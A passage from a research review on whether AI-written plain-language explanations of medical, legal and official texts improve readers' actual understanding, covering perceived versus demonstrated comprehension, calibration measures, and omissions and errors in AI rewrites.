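The test of the newer model left little room for improvement, because more than 80% of the participants had a university degree and most could already answer the questions after reading the original. Its results therefore don't show that the newer model explains things less well. By contrast, most people who read the original discharge letter got at least three of the five answers wrong. Guidroz and colleagues found the same pattern within their study, where simplification tended to help most with questions that fewer than 40% of people had answered correctly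 from the original. Some of those questions probably had low scores by chance and would have improved anyway, but chance alone is unlikely to produce gains as large as 38 points.

The letter and scan studies each tested only one original and one AI version. If the original was unusually bad, or the AI version unusually good, the result won't hold for other letters or reports, and adding participants wouldn't fix this. Researchers would learn more from ten letters with 80 readers each than from one letter with 800.

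### AI in medical consent

Results for consent forms fall between these extremes. AuntMinnieEurope's *ChatGPT-generated consent forms prove value* reports a study by Koç and colleagues on two radiology procedures. Patients who read ChatGPT's forms answered 82.9% of questions correctly, compared with 77.3% for standard forms. The gain was over five points for each procedure but was significant only when the researchers combined the results, as would be expected if each group was too small to detect a gain of this size. People with less education improved most relative to their scores on the standard forms.

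In *Comparison of artificial intelligence-assisted informed consent obtained before coronary angiography*, Aydin, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied patients about to have their first coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. They randomly assigned patients to the usual consent procedure or to one in which a chatbot based on ChatGPT took over part of the conversation. The chatbot group understood the risks significantly better, but the two groups were equally satisfied.

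This trial is especially valuable because the participants were real patients who faced the risks being explained. But it compared two whole procedures, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The chatbot may have worded the risks better, covered more of them or given patients more time. The researchers say time pressure is a main reason patients are poorly informed in ordinary consent. Giving another group the chatbot's text as a leaflet would have shown whether the conversation mattered.

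Few studies of AI in consent test patients. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Eighteen examined AI answers to patients' questions, ten examined AI-written consent documents, and only five used AI in the consent process itself. The review reports three randomized trials in its text but labels four studies as randomized trials in one of its tables.

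All 18 studies of patient education measured the accuracy of the answers and nine measured readability, which are both properties of the text. The reviewers rated only two of the 28 studies they graded as cross-sectional as good. They often rated the others lower for having no comparison group or using unvalidated questionnaires.

Even some randomized trials did not test what patients understood. In a trial on vasectomy, healthcare providers rated the understanding of patients who had used AI at 8.8 on average, compared with 6.7 for other patients. These ratings reflect the providers' impressions, and patients can easily seem to understand more than they do. *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* describes a trial with 60 patients in which doctors used ChatGPT to help answer questions before knee surgery. These patients were less anxious afterwards,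 but the researchers measured only anxiety, pain, knee problems and satisfaction, none of which shows whether a patient knows the risks of the operation.

The reviewers searched for studies in February 2025, so they could not include the newer trials of discharge letters and scan reports. Those trials provide much better evidence about reading, but neither involved people deciding on their own treatment.

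### Court rulings and legal concepts

Fewer studies have tested whether people understand AI explanations of law. *Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to an experiment comparing these explanations with ones written by experts. In it, 120 people each read summaries of five US Supreme Court rulings on subjects such as abortion and police searches. For each ruling, they read one summary, written either by GPT-4 or by legal professionals for the website Justia.

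Almost everyone could name the area of law, whichever summary they read. The second question was which side the ruling favored, for example whether the judges supported or opposed abortion rights. About 80% answered correctly after reading an AI summary, an improvement of roughly 11 points. Since guessing would give the right answer half the time, the difference in actual knowledge may well be larger.

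But GPT-4 was instructed to write for a 13-year-old, while the Justia summaries by human experts had a readability score suited to university graduates. The experiment therefore shows that a simple AI summary is easier to understand than a difficult human one, but not how AI compares with a lawyer who is trying to write simply.

The instructions may also have helped by telling GPT-4 to persuade the reader that the ruling was right, since a text that argues for one side makes it easy to see which side won. Someone could answer correctly without understanding the Court's reasons or the limits of the ruling, which people need to understand to know how it affects them. The researchers accept that they lost some precision in making their summaries more accessible.

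They had also put a lot of work into the instructions. When they simply asked for the key arguments in one ruling, GPT-4 wrote 2,200 words and left terms such as "petitioners" and "rational-basis review" unexplained. Models have improved greatly since then, but an experiment that uses instructions written by experts still can't show what people get when they write their own.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling* (2024) reports randomized trials in which people without legal training learned ten legal concepts from definitions, either alone or with a story by an AI model. The stories improved comprehension among non-native speakers, who also remembered more in a later test. AI models also generated the multiple-choice questions in the researchers' collection, which could favor the stories if the questions and stories emphasize the same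 details. A human teacher's story might have worked equally well.

Other research measures what people think of legal advice. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), 100 people said how willing they were to act on advice from ChatGPT-4o and from British lawyers. Lay people could tell the two apart but still favored the AI advice. This makes testing understanding more urgent, because people who are keen to act on advice will do themselves more harm if they have misunderstood it.

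The people who most need legal explanations may also read them differently from paid volunteers. In a survey for *JudgmentLens*, 29 of 34 people who had been through legal proceedings said that difficulty understanding the judgment had left them anxious, helpless or dissatisfied. None of the experiments on legal texts put readers under that kind of pressure.

### Conversations with a chatbot

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers chose the source text, wrote the request to the AI model and gave participants the result. People who use a chatbot on their own have to choose the text and write the request themselves, and they can make mistakes in either step.

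*LexPilot* (2026) describes a small test with sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students. They looked at the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes, then wrote a request for legal advice from memory, as if they were the person suing. Law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered most important, while the other students included 68.1%, although their requests were nearly as long.

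People might leave out less when they describe their own disputes, which they know much better than a case they have seen for two minutes, but they might still not realize which facts matter. The tenant in the earlier example might ask a chatbot to explain the court notice without mentioning that it arrived 12 days ago. Even if the chatbot explained the 14-day deadline perfectly, the tenant might not notice that only two days are left.

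Several studies have looked at how people use chatbots to learn about their rights, risks and obligations, but not at how much they understand as a result. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analyzed 3,847 questions that 1,252 people asked GPT-4 through a Czech legal organization. It recorded, for instance, whether people described the facts of their case and whether they wanted information or advice. Questions like these would be good material for a comprehension test because they show what real users leave out.

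Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, tested a browser extension that gives an overview of a website's privacy policy and lets users ask a chatbot about it. The 22 participants became more aware of privacy issues but were unsure whether to trust the tool. The researchers interpreted what participants said and did, a method that is good for finding design problems but can't show how much comprehension improved.

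In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent* (2024), 86 people, some of them medical staff, talked with ChatGPT-4 in a simulated consent process for tonsil removal. All of them used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether they would have understood less from a surgeon or a leaflet.

An experiment could measure the effect of conversation by giving everyone the same invented case and randomly assigning them to one of three groups. The first group would read the source text, the second would read a fixed AI explanation, and the third would read that same explanation and then be free to question the chatbot. The difference in understanding between the second and third groups would be the effect of the conversation, including any extra time people spend on it. Comparing people in the third group who asked many questions with those who asked few would be misleading, because people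 ask more when they are confused or unusually careful.

The researchers should also give the model the whole case and have it answer the test questions itself. If it gets 95% right on its own but people who talk with it get only 60%, a more knowledgeable model may not help them much. The saved conversations would show whether people left out important facts or misread correct answers.

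## Feeling that one has understood

Researchers randomly assigned 60 people, half of them with little education, to hear a police caution, read it, or do both. Nearly all (95%) said they fully understood it. But on a test developed for the Scottish caution, 5% of those who only heard it showed full understanding, compared with 40% of those who only read it and 35% of those who did both.

The 95% measures perceived understanding, and the other percentages measure demonstrated understanding. The difference between the two is the gap:

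gap = share who claim to understand − share who show it

Across the three groups, 95% of people claimed to understand the caution fully. If that rate was the same in each group, the gap between claimed and actual understanding was 90 percentage points for people who heard the caution, 55 for those who read it and 60 for those who did both. The true gaps may differ a little if the rate varied. Only three of the 60 people did not claim full understanding, so even if all three were in the listening group, and each group had 20 people, the gap there would still be 80 points.

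The size of the gap also depends on the comprehension threshold. If the threshold is full understanding, someone who missed a single point would fail. People who say they "fully understand" may also mean only that they followed the caution and noticed nothing strange. A lower threshold would shrink the gap, but it would have to be much lower to close it.

An officer learns almost nothing from a person's claim to have understood. Of the 60 people, 57 said they had understood, but about 16 (27%) showed full understanding. Even if all 16 were among the 57, only 28% of those who said they had understood would have been right.

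In the Scottish research on people with intellectual disabilities, all 30 participants claimed to have understood the caution, but Rendall, MacMahon and Kidd judged that none had an adequate understanding of either version. Some police forces don't rely on such claims. In every British interview that *Confession to Make* examined, officers had suspects explain what each of the three parts of the caution meant, but officers in the American cases did not.

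Readers of other official texts are similarly confident. *A randomized controlled trial to test the effect of simplified guidance* reports that people rated COVID-19 guidance "very" easy to understand on average but answered only two thirds of the questions about it correctly, although they earned a bonus for each right answer. In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, 335 mock jurors received one of two versions of a judge's instructions. With both versions, jurors rated their own understanding between 5.5 and 5.6 out of 6 on average. The new version made them more skeptical of eyewitnesses but no better at telling strong evidence from weak.

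### Summaries with similar ratings and different results

When nearly everyone gives a high rating, ratings can't show which of two texts people understand better. The clearest example with AI-written text comes from medical research. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used 50 abstracts of scientific papers, each with a plain summary written by a person. GPT-4 wrote six other summaries of each abstract, each from a different prompt. One prompt asked only for plain language, four each added one further request (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), and the last asked for all four.

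The readers were 150 American crowd workers without medical training, who did not know where the summaries came from. For each summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and results, then rated the summary's simplicity and coherence from 1 to 5. After the summary disappeared from the screen, they wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they saw the summary next to the original abstract and rated how informative and faithful the summary was and whether it gave enough background.

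| Measure | AI summaries compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Readability formulas | All six AI versions scored as easier to read |
| Readers' ratings | Mostly no significant difference, and no AI version rated significantly higher on anything |
| Multiple-choice questions | Significantly fewer correct answers |
| Recall | Slightly higher for some AI versions, but not significantly |

The AI summaries had better readability scores, and readers rated the AI and human summaries about equally, so a hospital relying on either measure would have had no reason to choose the human ones. Yet readers answered questions better after reading the human summaries. Readers also gave the lowest ratings for simplicity to the version that GPT-4 had been prompted to make simple.

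The result has some weaknesses. The paper's discussion says recall also favored the human summaries, but its results show no significant difference. The recall score counted words the reader's answer shared with the summary, so a reader who remembered a point but reworded it could lose credit. Another AI model wrote the multiple-choice questions, which the researchers checked. Their description of the method does not say whether the questions came from the abstract or the human summary. If they came from the human summary, its readers had an advantage.

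Crowd workers also gave many unusable answers. The researchers collected 1,750 sets of responses, of which 1,346 were complete. Only 459 remained after they excluded people who had failed an attention check or been unusually fast or slow. The comparison in the table uses all 1,346, so it includes people who were barely reading. But careless answers usually shrink a difference between texts rather than create one, so they probably don't explain why the human summaries did better. A more serious limitation is that models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and a current one might well match the human writers.

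In the stricter selection, people who gave a summary higher ratings also tended to answer more questions correctly. Faithfulness ratings predicted scores best and simplicity ratings least well. A simplicity rating one standard deviation higher went with a score about 3.7 percentage points higher. With only three questions, each right answer adds 33 points, so the simplicity rating would have to be nine standard deviations higher to predict one more right answer. One of ten automatic measures, which checks whether a program can answer questions from the summary, did about as well as the readers' ratings.

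Readers rated simplicity after answering the questions. A person who has just struggled with three questions has a better idea of how much they understood, so ratings collected straight after reading, as on most websites and forms, may well predict comprehension even less.

### Ratings under the name of comprehension

Some researchers collect only ratings and call the result comprehension. In *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Grok-4 rewrite 33 Chinese consent forms for student counseling. They report that scores for "reading comprehension" rose from 19.0 out of 30 for the originals to 22.3 for GPT-5's versions and 22.1 for Grok-4's.

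Ten student volunteers, none of them counseling clients, rated each form from 1 to 5 on comprehensibility, clarity, trustworthiness, friendliness, professionalism and acceptability. The "reading comprehension" score is the sum of these six ratings; the volunteers answered no questions about what the forms said. Only the comprehensibility and clarity ratings concern understanding, and they measure perceived understanding. For GPT-5, these two account for 1.63 points of the 3.3-point gain, and the rest comes from higher ratings on the other four qualities.

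A form could therefore raise its "reading comprehension" by sounding warmer. Suppose a rewrite replaced the rule on when a counselor must break confidentiality with a reassurance that the service takes privacy seriously. Volunteers might rate the new version higher on all six qualities, but a student who read it would not know that the counselor may have to tell someone about a threat of suicide.

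The volunteers also disagreed a lot. The reliability of their combined ratings was 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging ten people's ratings cancels out much of their disagreement, so a standard formula can estimate how reliable one volunteer would be:

reliability of one rater = 0.59 / (10 − 9 × 0.59) ≈ 0.13

One student's opinion of a form thus barely predicts the next student's. The rewrites may still be better. Five experts found that they contained more of the specific information a consent form needs, and the volunteers' average ratings of clarity rose much higher. But Luo and colleagues claim more than they measured when they conclude that rewriting improved clients' understanding.

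The label matters because readers often see only a paper's abstract, and reviewers may count such a result as evidence about comprehension. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) ran a similar experiment and labeled it accurately. They showed 128 people charts of how AI systems reach decisions, with and without written explanations from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised what they consistently call "perceived understanding" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the gain was largest for people who had seen the fewest such charts. They acknowledge that they did not objectively test what people understood.

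They also found that trust in the AI systems rose by 0.26 points, and their analysis suggests that this was partly because people felt they understood more. The experiment could not show that the feeling of understanding caused the rise, because the researchers did not vary that feeling separately. If it did, an explanation that gives people a false sense of understanding may also make them trust a system too much.

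### Measuring both kinds of understanding

*Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026), a survey in Romania, measured both how well people understood a text and how well they felt they had understood it. The 275 adults surveyed read a consent text, not written by AI, for an invented medical test. They answered eight multiple-choice questions, then rated how well they had understood. They averaged 6.81 correct answers out of 8 and rated their understanding at 4.22 out of 5.

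Comparing these averages as percentages means little, although they nearly match (6.81 is 85% of 8, and 4.22 is 84% of 5). Someone who gives a rating of 4 out of 5 is not claiming to have understood 80% of the text, and the lowest rating on such a scale is usually 1, not 0. Harder questions would also have lowered the scores without changing the text or how well people understood it.

The correlation between ratings and scores is more informative. It was 0.35, where 1 would mean that the ratings put people in exactly the same order as the scores. This means that if two people differ in both rating and score, the one who feels surer has the higher score only about six times in ten. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because so many people scored 7 or 8 that the scores varied little.

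About 95% of people answered the easiest questions correctly, but only 65% got the hardest one right. The researchers say that people understood concrete matters, such as the purpose and risks of the procedure, better than what consent implies and what happens if a patient refuses. Yet 52% of participants said they needed no further explanation. Feeling familiar with medical terms had almost no correlation with the score (0.06), and the 23 participants who worked in healthcare scored slightly lower than the others.

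Tănase and colleagues recruited people through Facebook, WhatsApp and email. Most had a university degree, and none faced a real procedure. A frightened patient might understand less and also feel less sure, so the gap between felt and actual understanding could be wider or narrower in real patients.

### Does fluent wording raise confidence?

Readers who don't already know the right answer can't check their understanding against it, so they rely on signs such as how easily they read the text. A tenant who stumbles over "default judgment" in a court notice realizes that they have missed something. An AI explanation in everyday words removes this warning, which is fine if it also removes the difficulty. But if the explanation leaves out the deadline for asking for more time, no difficult wording alerts the tenant to the gap, and they may feel that everything is clear. This is misleading fluency,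 in which easy wording makes readers more confident without improving their understanding to match.

Psychologists have found that people often overrate their knowledge until they have to use it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes Rozenblit and Keil's work on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people felt they knew how bicycles and zippers worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain the details. The paper also describes research by Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

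A good test of whether fluent writing misleads readers would compare a smooth and a clumsy explanation of the same facts, and measure both confidence and comprehension. Existing studies of AI text test only parts of this, and their results don't all agree.

The results of *JudgmentLens* come closest to the predicted pattern. With the AI reading aid, participants read court judgments faster and with less effort than with an ordinary PDF, and they felt that they understood the court's decision better, but their comprehension scores did not differ reliably. However, a study of sixteen people is too small to rule out a real gain in comprehension. The aid also rearranged the judgment and linked explanations to the original passages, and any of these features could have raised readers' confidence. Reaching a similar score in less time is also a benefit.

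In the much larger Google experiment, Guidroz and colleagues found that people rated the simplified texts 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale, alongside the 3.9-point gain in correct answers. In the study of medical summaries, the AI versions had better readability scores but readers did not find them simpler, so fluent wording didn't inflate the ratings. But readers' ratings didn't reflect that they had understood less. The evidence that people don't notice what they have missed is therefore stronger than the evidence that fluent wording makes this worse.

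Longer explanations can also raise people's confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question and an AI model's answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In one part of the research, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Others were much shorter, and some gave only the model's confidence, in about nine words. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were in the answer.

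The extra words did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if people were guessing. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word statements, a difference too small to show that either helped more. In another part of the research, the models' internal probabilities did far better, at about 0.75 to 0.78. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers calls the mismatch between what models know and what people think the models know a "calibration gap".

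This is only indirect evidence about misleading fluency, because people judged the AI's answer, not their own understanding. Someone can understand a wrong answer or trust a correct one they have misunderstood. The questions also came from academic subjects and trivia, and the models were older. Still, a tenant who receives a long explanation of a notice may also take its length as a sign that nothing is missing.

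Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, asked people how confident they would feel about acting on legal advice, on a scale from 1 to 9. When the researchers hid who had written it, ChatGPT's advice scored 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 new participants, ChatGPT's advice scored 7.08 and the lawyers' 6.82. When people knew the source, there was no significant difference.

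People preferred the AI's advice even though it was shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average, compared with 170) and harder to read. It scored 72 on a readability formula that counts anything above 60 as very difficult, while the lawyers' advice scored 57. The researchers suggest that people may have taken complexity as a sign of quality. They also point out that chatbots tend to sound sure of themselves, while lawyers hedge. On a "no pets" clause, for example, the lawyer warned the tenant that one possible argument would be hard to make. An honest warning like this may well lower confidence, but it would be a mistake to count that against the lawyer.

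Schneiders and colleagues checked neither the accuracy of the advice nor how well people understood it, so their results can't show whether people were too confident in the AI or not confident enough in the lawyers. But the results suggest that fluency, in the sense of short words and sentences, isn't the whole explanation. An assured tone and legal vocabulary may have a similar effect, even in a text that is hard to read.

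Wording can also make confidence more accurate. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure". When the researchers selected only the answers whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence came closer to the model's true accuracy. A chatbot could likewise tell the tenant, "The notice doesn't say whether illness is an excuse." This would alert the tenant to a gap in the chatbot's information, but the chatbot would still have to ask questions to find out what the tenant has misread.

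### When to ask people how well they understood

Self-reports are most useful when people admit that they did not understand. Few people have a reason to fake confusion about a consent form, so a patient who says "I don't follow this part" probably needs help. People rarely say this when asked about a whole text, but they say it more often when asked about a single topic. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, 76 people who had received the standard form rated their understanding of each of several topics. Only four rated their understanding of the study's purpose as poor, but 20 gave that rating for how to withdraw from the study.

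*Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences* found a similar pattern in research on diabetes in pregnancy. The women felt they understood most topics very well but were less sure about compensation, risks and whom to contact. A hospital can use answers like these to decide which parts of a form to rewrite first, but they can't show that people understood the other parts.

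Researchers can learn some things only by asking people, such as whether a letter left them anxious or whether they would trust an explanation. They should also ask whether people plan to consult anyone else, since a person who has misunderstood but intends to call a lawyer is in less danger than one who feels no need to. Each of these needs a separate question, because "Was the text clear?", "Did you understand it?" and "Would you act on it?" can have different answers, and adding up the answers hides the differences, as it did for the counseling forms.

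### A confidence rating for every answer

To find out which parts of a text people are wrongly sure about, the tester can ask "How sure are you that this answer is right?" after each test question, before revealing the correct answer. One rating for the whole text can't show this. People can answer from 0% to 100%, or from 50% if there are only two options, because a guess is then right half the time. People who are uncomfortable with percentages can choose "guessing", "fairly sure" or "certain" instead, and the tester can compare how often the answers in each category are right.

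Percentages have the advantage that they allow a direct comparison with the results. If people are well calibrated, 70% of the answers they are 70% sure about will be right. Suppose readers of an AI explanation give 100 answers:

| Confidence | Number of answers | Right answers | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
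| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30 points |

The calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each row:

calibration error = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 18 points

All the differences in this example come from overconfidence, but the formula ignores direction, so a group that is too cautious could have the same error. The tester should therefore also compare average confidence (76% here) with the share of right answers (58%). When people judged GPT-3.5's answers, their calibration error was about 29 points, whether or not they thought they knew the subject well.

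If people get 60% of the answers right and say "60%" every time, their calibration error is zero, but their ratings don't show which answers are wrong. The tester can check for this by measuring, as Steyvers and colleagues did, the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one. In the table, that chance is 0.53 if ties count as half, so these readers' confidence barely indicates which of their answers are right.

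For a single important question, it is simpler to count how many people were right or wrong and how many were sure. For example, two groups of 100 tenants might each read a different explanation of the court notice, then say whether Sam can still ask for more time on day 20.

| Answer | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | 50 | 35 |
| Right but unsure | 10 | 25 |
| Wrong but unsure | 5 | 30 |
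| Wrong and sure | 35 | 10 |

In both groups, 60 people are right, so the two explanations would score the same on an ordinary test. But 35 readers of explanation A are sure of a wrong answer, compared with 10 readers of explanation B. These people are the least likely to check the notice again or call the court. However, 25 readers of explanation B doubt a right answer and may spend time or money confirming it. Most people would probably accept that drawback for a deadline that could decide a case.

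The tester should also ask people for one overall rating of how well they understood, straight after reading and before any questions. Taking a test can change how well people think they understood, and ordinary readers of an AI explanation aren't tested. If the rating drops sharply after the test, people were too confident when they finished reading. That earlier feeling matters most because people have it when they decide whether to sign, reply or ask for help.

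Confidence questions may also affect the test scores, since they may make people think harder about their answers. Researchers can check this by leaving the questions out for a randomly chosen half of the participants and comparing the scores. Seven answers from one reader are too few to tell overconfidence from bad luck, so figures like the calibration error describe an explanation's readers as a group. For an individual, it is more useful to look for any wrong answer they were sure about and go over that point with them again.

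## Clear explanations that are wrong or incomplete

In the fall of 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners check the city's rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that it got some of the rules badly wrong. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), businesses that followed its answers would have broken the law, for example by taking a cut of employees' tips. The chatbot also told users that they could refuse cash, although city law forbids this.

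A café owner could easily understand that answer, restate it in their own words and apply it to a customer holding a ten-dollar bill. The owner would get full marks on a test based on the chatbot's answer, even though following that answer and turning the customer away would break the law.

The city kept the chatbot online, improved some of its answers and added a warning not to use them as legal advice. Such a warning doesn't help much, because it appears beside both right and wrong answers. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing the city around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4.

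### Faithful texts and successful readers

An explanation can be faithful to its source or not, and a reader can understand the explanation or not. This gives four combinations:

| | Reader understands the explanation | Reader misunderstands the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** | Reader knows the rule | Reader is wrong about the rule, and clearer wording may help |
| **Unfaithful explanation** | Reader is wrong about the rule but passes a test based on the explanation | Reader fails the test, and is usually wrong about the rule too |

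Both readers in the left column pass a test based on the explanation, which is why the questions should come from the source text.

When an explanation is false, clearer wording misleads more people. Suppose 1,000 business owners ask a chatbot whether they can refuse cash, and it wrongly says yes. If the answer is so badly written that only 60% understand it, 600 owners end up with a false belief. Clearer wording that raises comprehension to 90% increases that number to 900. Confusing wording also gives people a reason to check the answer elsewhere.

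### What an omission costs

Most unfaithful explanations are not flatly false like the answer about cash. More often they are correct as far as they go but leave something out. A simple product gives the cost:

share of the source's points that readers learn = share that the explanation keeps × share of those that readers grasp

If an explanation keeps 80% of the key points in its source, and readers grasp 90% of those, they learn 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of the key points, like the readers of explanation A in the earlier consent form example. The explanation helps only if people would have grasped fewer than 72% of the points by reading the source.

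By the same formula, if readers grasp 75% of the points in a source, an explanation that keeps 80% of those points matches the source only if readers grasp 94% of what it keeps (0.75 / 0.80). An explanation that keeps only half of the points can't match the source, even if readers grasp everything in it.

This comparison assumes that people would otherwise read the source, but many would not. For someone who would never have opened a 21-page consent form, learning 72% of it is a large improvement. The formula also leaves out what readers already know.

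Coverage treats all points as equal, which is its main weakness. If the court notice in the earlier example also gave the court's opening hours, an explanation that left them out would have the same coverage as one that left out the deadline for requesting more time. But the tenant may only waste a trip if they don't know the opening hours, whereas they may lose the case if they don't know the deadline. Leaving out an exception or a deadline can reverse the advice for the people it applies to, and an average over all points doesn't show this.

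Small losses also add up in a long text. If an explanation has an 80% chance of keeping each of ten points, and the chances are independent, it has an 11% chance of keeping all ten (0.8¹⁰). That rises to 60% if the chance for each point is 95%, and to 90% if it is 99%.

### When police officers explain the caution

Human explanations have this problem too, for example when police officers in England and Wales put the caution into their own words. In *Reading the rights* (2000), Cotterill studied 100 detained people and 50 officers and found that the officers' explanations varied considerably. Some may have been harder to understand than the caution itself. Cotterill considers it unreasonable to expect officers without linguistic training to do this, and discusses giving them standard paraphrases instead, much as American judges read model instructions to juries.

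Cotterill is mainly concerned with clarity, but improvised wording can also misstate the caution, since nobody checks a sentence that an officer makes up on the spot. A chatbot likewise writes a new explanation each time. Standard paraphrases would suit the caution because every suspect hears the same text, and a hospital could similarly approve one plain version of a consent form. But standard paraphrases can't help a tenant who pastes a landlord's letter into a chatbot. Dave (2026) makes this distinction for health information in *Who Reviews the Rewrite?*. Experts can review an institution's rewrite before patients see it, but patients who ask a chatbot themselves can't count on any review.

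### What gets lost in medical rewrites

The 80% in the calculation above is realistic. In *New Frontiers in Health Literacy*, ChatGPT rewrote 26 health texts for people with low literacy, and the rewrites kept 80% of the key messages on average. The standard deviation was 15 points, so if the results followed a bell curve, about one rewrite in six kept less than 65%.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, found much heavier losses. Six AI models rewrote 100 abstracts of medical papers for different reading levels and lengths. GPT-4 then listed, in the originals and the rewrites, every link between a disease and a related factor, such as a cause, symptom or drug. The rewrites kept only about half of the originals' links. A rewrite that has to be 75% shorter will inevitably lose some, but even those meant to be longer than the original lost about a third or more.

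These two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure coverage against different lists. A list of key messages contains what a patient needs to know, while a list of every link in a research abstract also includes details that a good editor would cut, such as a rare gene mutation. Chen and Wang's figure therefore overstates the harm to patients. It also relies on GPT-4's counting, although spot checks by people put its error rate below 10% at each stage. Their more worrying finding is that the models lost more information when writing for middle-school readers than for postgraduates, so people who ask for the simplest text may get the least complete one.

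Research on real consent forms shows more clearly which details disappear. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined the forms that seven South Korean hospitals use for liver surgery. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o to rewrite each form for a first-year middle school student while keeping all essential information. The rewrites were about 25% shorter and scored much higher on readability. Liver specialists then rated both versions without knowing which was which.

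The average rating for the description of risks fell from 2.29 to 1.92, where individual forms were rated between 1 and 3. The drop was not quite statistically significant in a simple before-and-after comparison (P = 0.06), but it was significant in an analysis that allowed for differences between hospitals and between reviewers (P = 0.01). Ratings for benefits and alternatives hardly changed. The result is uncertain because there were only seven forms, and one hospital's description of risks improved.

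ChatGPT usually kept the list of possible complications but cut details about how severe they could be, what they could lead to and how doctors would treat them. A patient could learn from the new form that liver failure is possible, and answer a question about that correctly, without knowing when it is especially likely. A checklist that only names each complication would not reveal the missing details either.

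In *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents*, by contrast, three physicians compared consent forms from 15 large American hospitals with AI-simplified versions and agreed that the content was comparable in all 15 pairs. A malpractice defense attorney judged that both versions met the same legal standard. The physicians co-wrote the study, so they knew what it was testing, but the result suggests that a model can simplify a short form without serious loss of content. These forms had a median length of 651 words, while the Korean forms averaged nearly 1,500.

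### Errors in simplified law

Replacing a word in a legal text with an everyday synonym can change the rule. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, give the example of "automobile" and "vehicle". Under Quebec law, a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, so swapping the two words changes what an insurance policy covers.

They had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms, and five law students rated how well each version kept the legal meaning, from 1 to 10. The students first chose a band: accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or completely wrong (1). Then they took off a point for each error of four types:

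- **Hallucination:** the simplified text contains a fact that is not in the original, such as cover for an extra risk.
- **Omission:** an essential fact is missing, such as the maximum payout.
- **Inconsistency:** the text switches between different words for the same legal term.
- **Confusion:** the text contradicts the original, for example about when a customer has to report a claim.

The students gave the same rating only 26% of the time. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) reanalyzed their ratings and found two groups. Three students gave an average rating of 7.61 (accurate), and the other two gave 4.34 (imprecise). For 63% of the passages, the ratings were at least six points apart. The students saw each passage without the rest of the contract, so they may have made different assumptions about the context. Whatever the reason for the disagreement, an overall score from a single expert is weak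 evidence of whether an explanation is safe to use.

Counting specific errors works better. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* had four AI models each explain 60 difficult articles of Vietnamese law twice, with a practical example, for a total of 480 explanations. Law students rated the explanations' accuracy from 1 to 5 and marked nine types of error. Pairs of students agreed well on the errors (kappa = 0.72).

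| Model | Accuracy rating | Errors in 120 explanations | Omitted exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.71 | 196 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.65 | 141 | 23 |
| Grok-1 | 4.39 | 89 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 3.78 | 168 | 22 |

The model with the best accuracy rating made the most errors. One reason may be that clarity counted for 20% of the "accuracy" rating, so a clearly written mistake could earn points. The four models had different weaknesses. GPT-4o often oversimplified, while Grok-1 never left out a core element of an article. But all four omitted exceptions about equally often, so choosing a different one would not have solved that problem.

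The most common error was an example with the wrong legal conclusion (110 of 594 errors). Many readers rely on the example to work out what a rule means for them, so a wrong example can lead them to misapply a rule that was stated correctly. An application test would reveal this problem, which a paraphrase test might miss.

These models are all several generations old, and the articles were chosen for their difficulty, so the numbers don't indicate how often a current chatbot gets an ordinary question wrong.

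### Claims that grow in the summary

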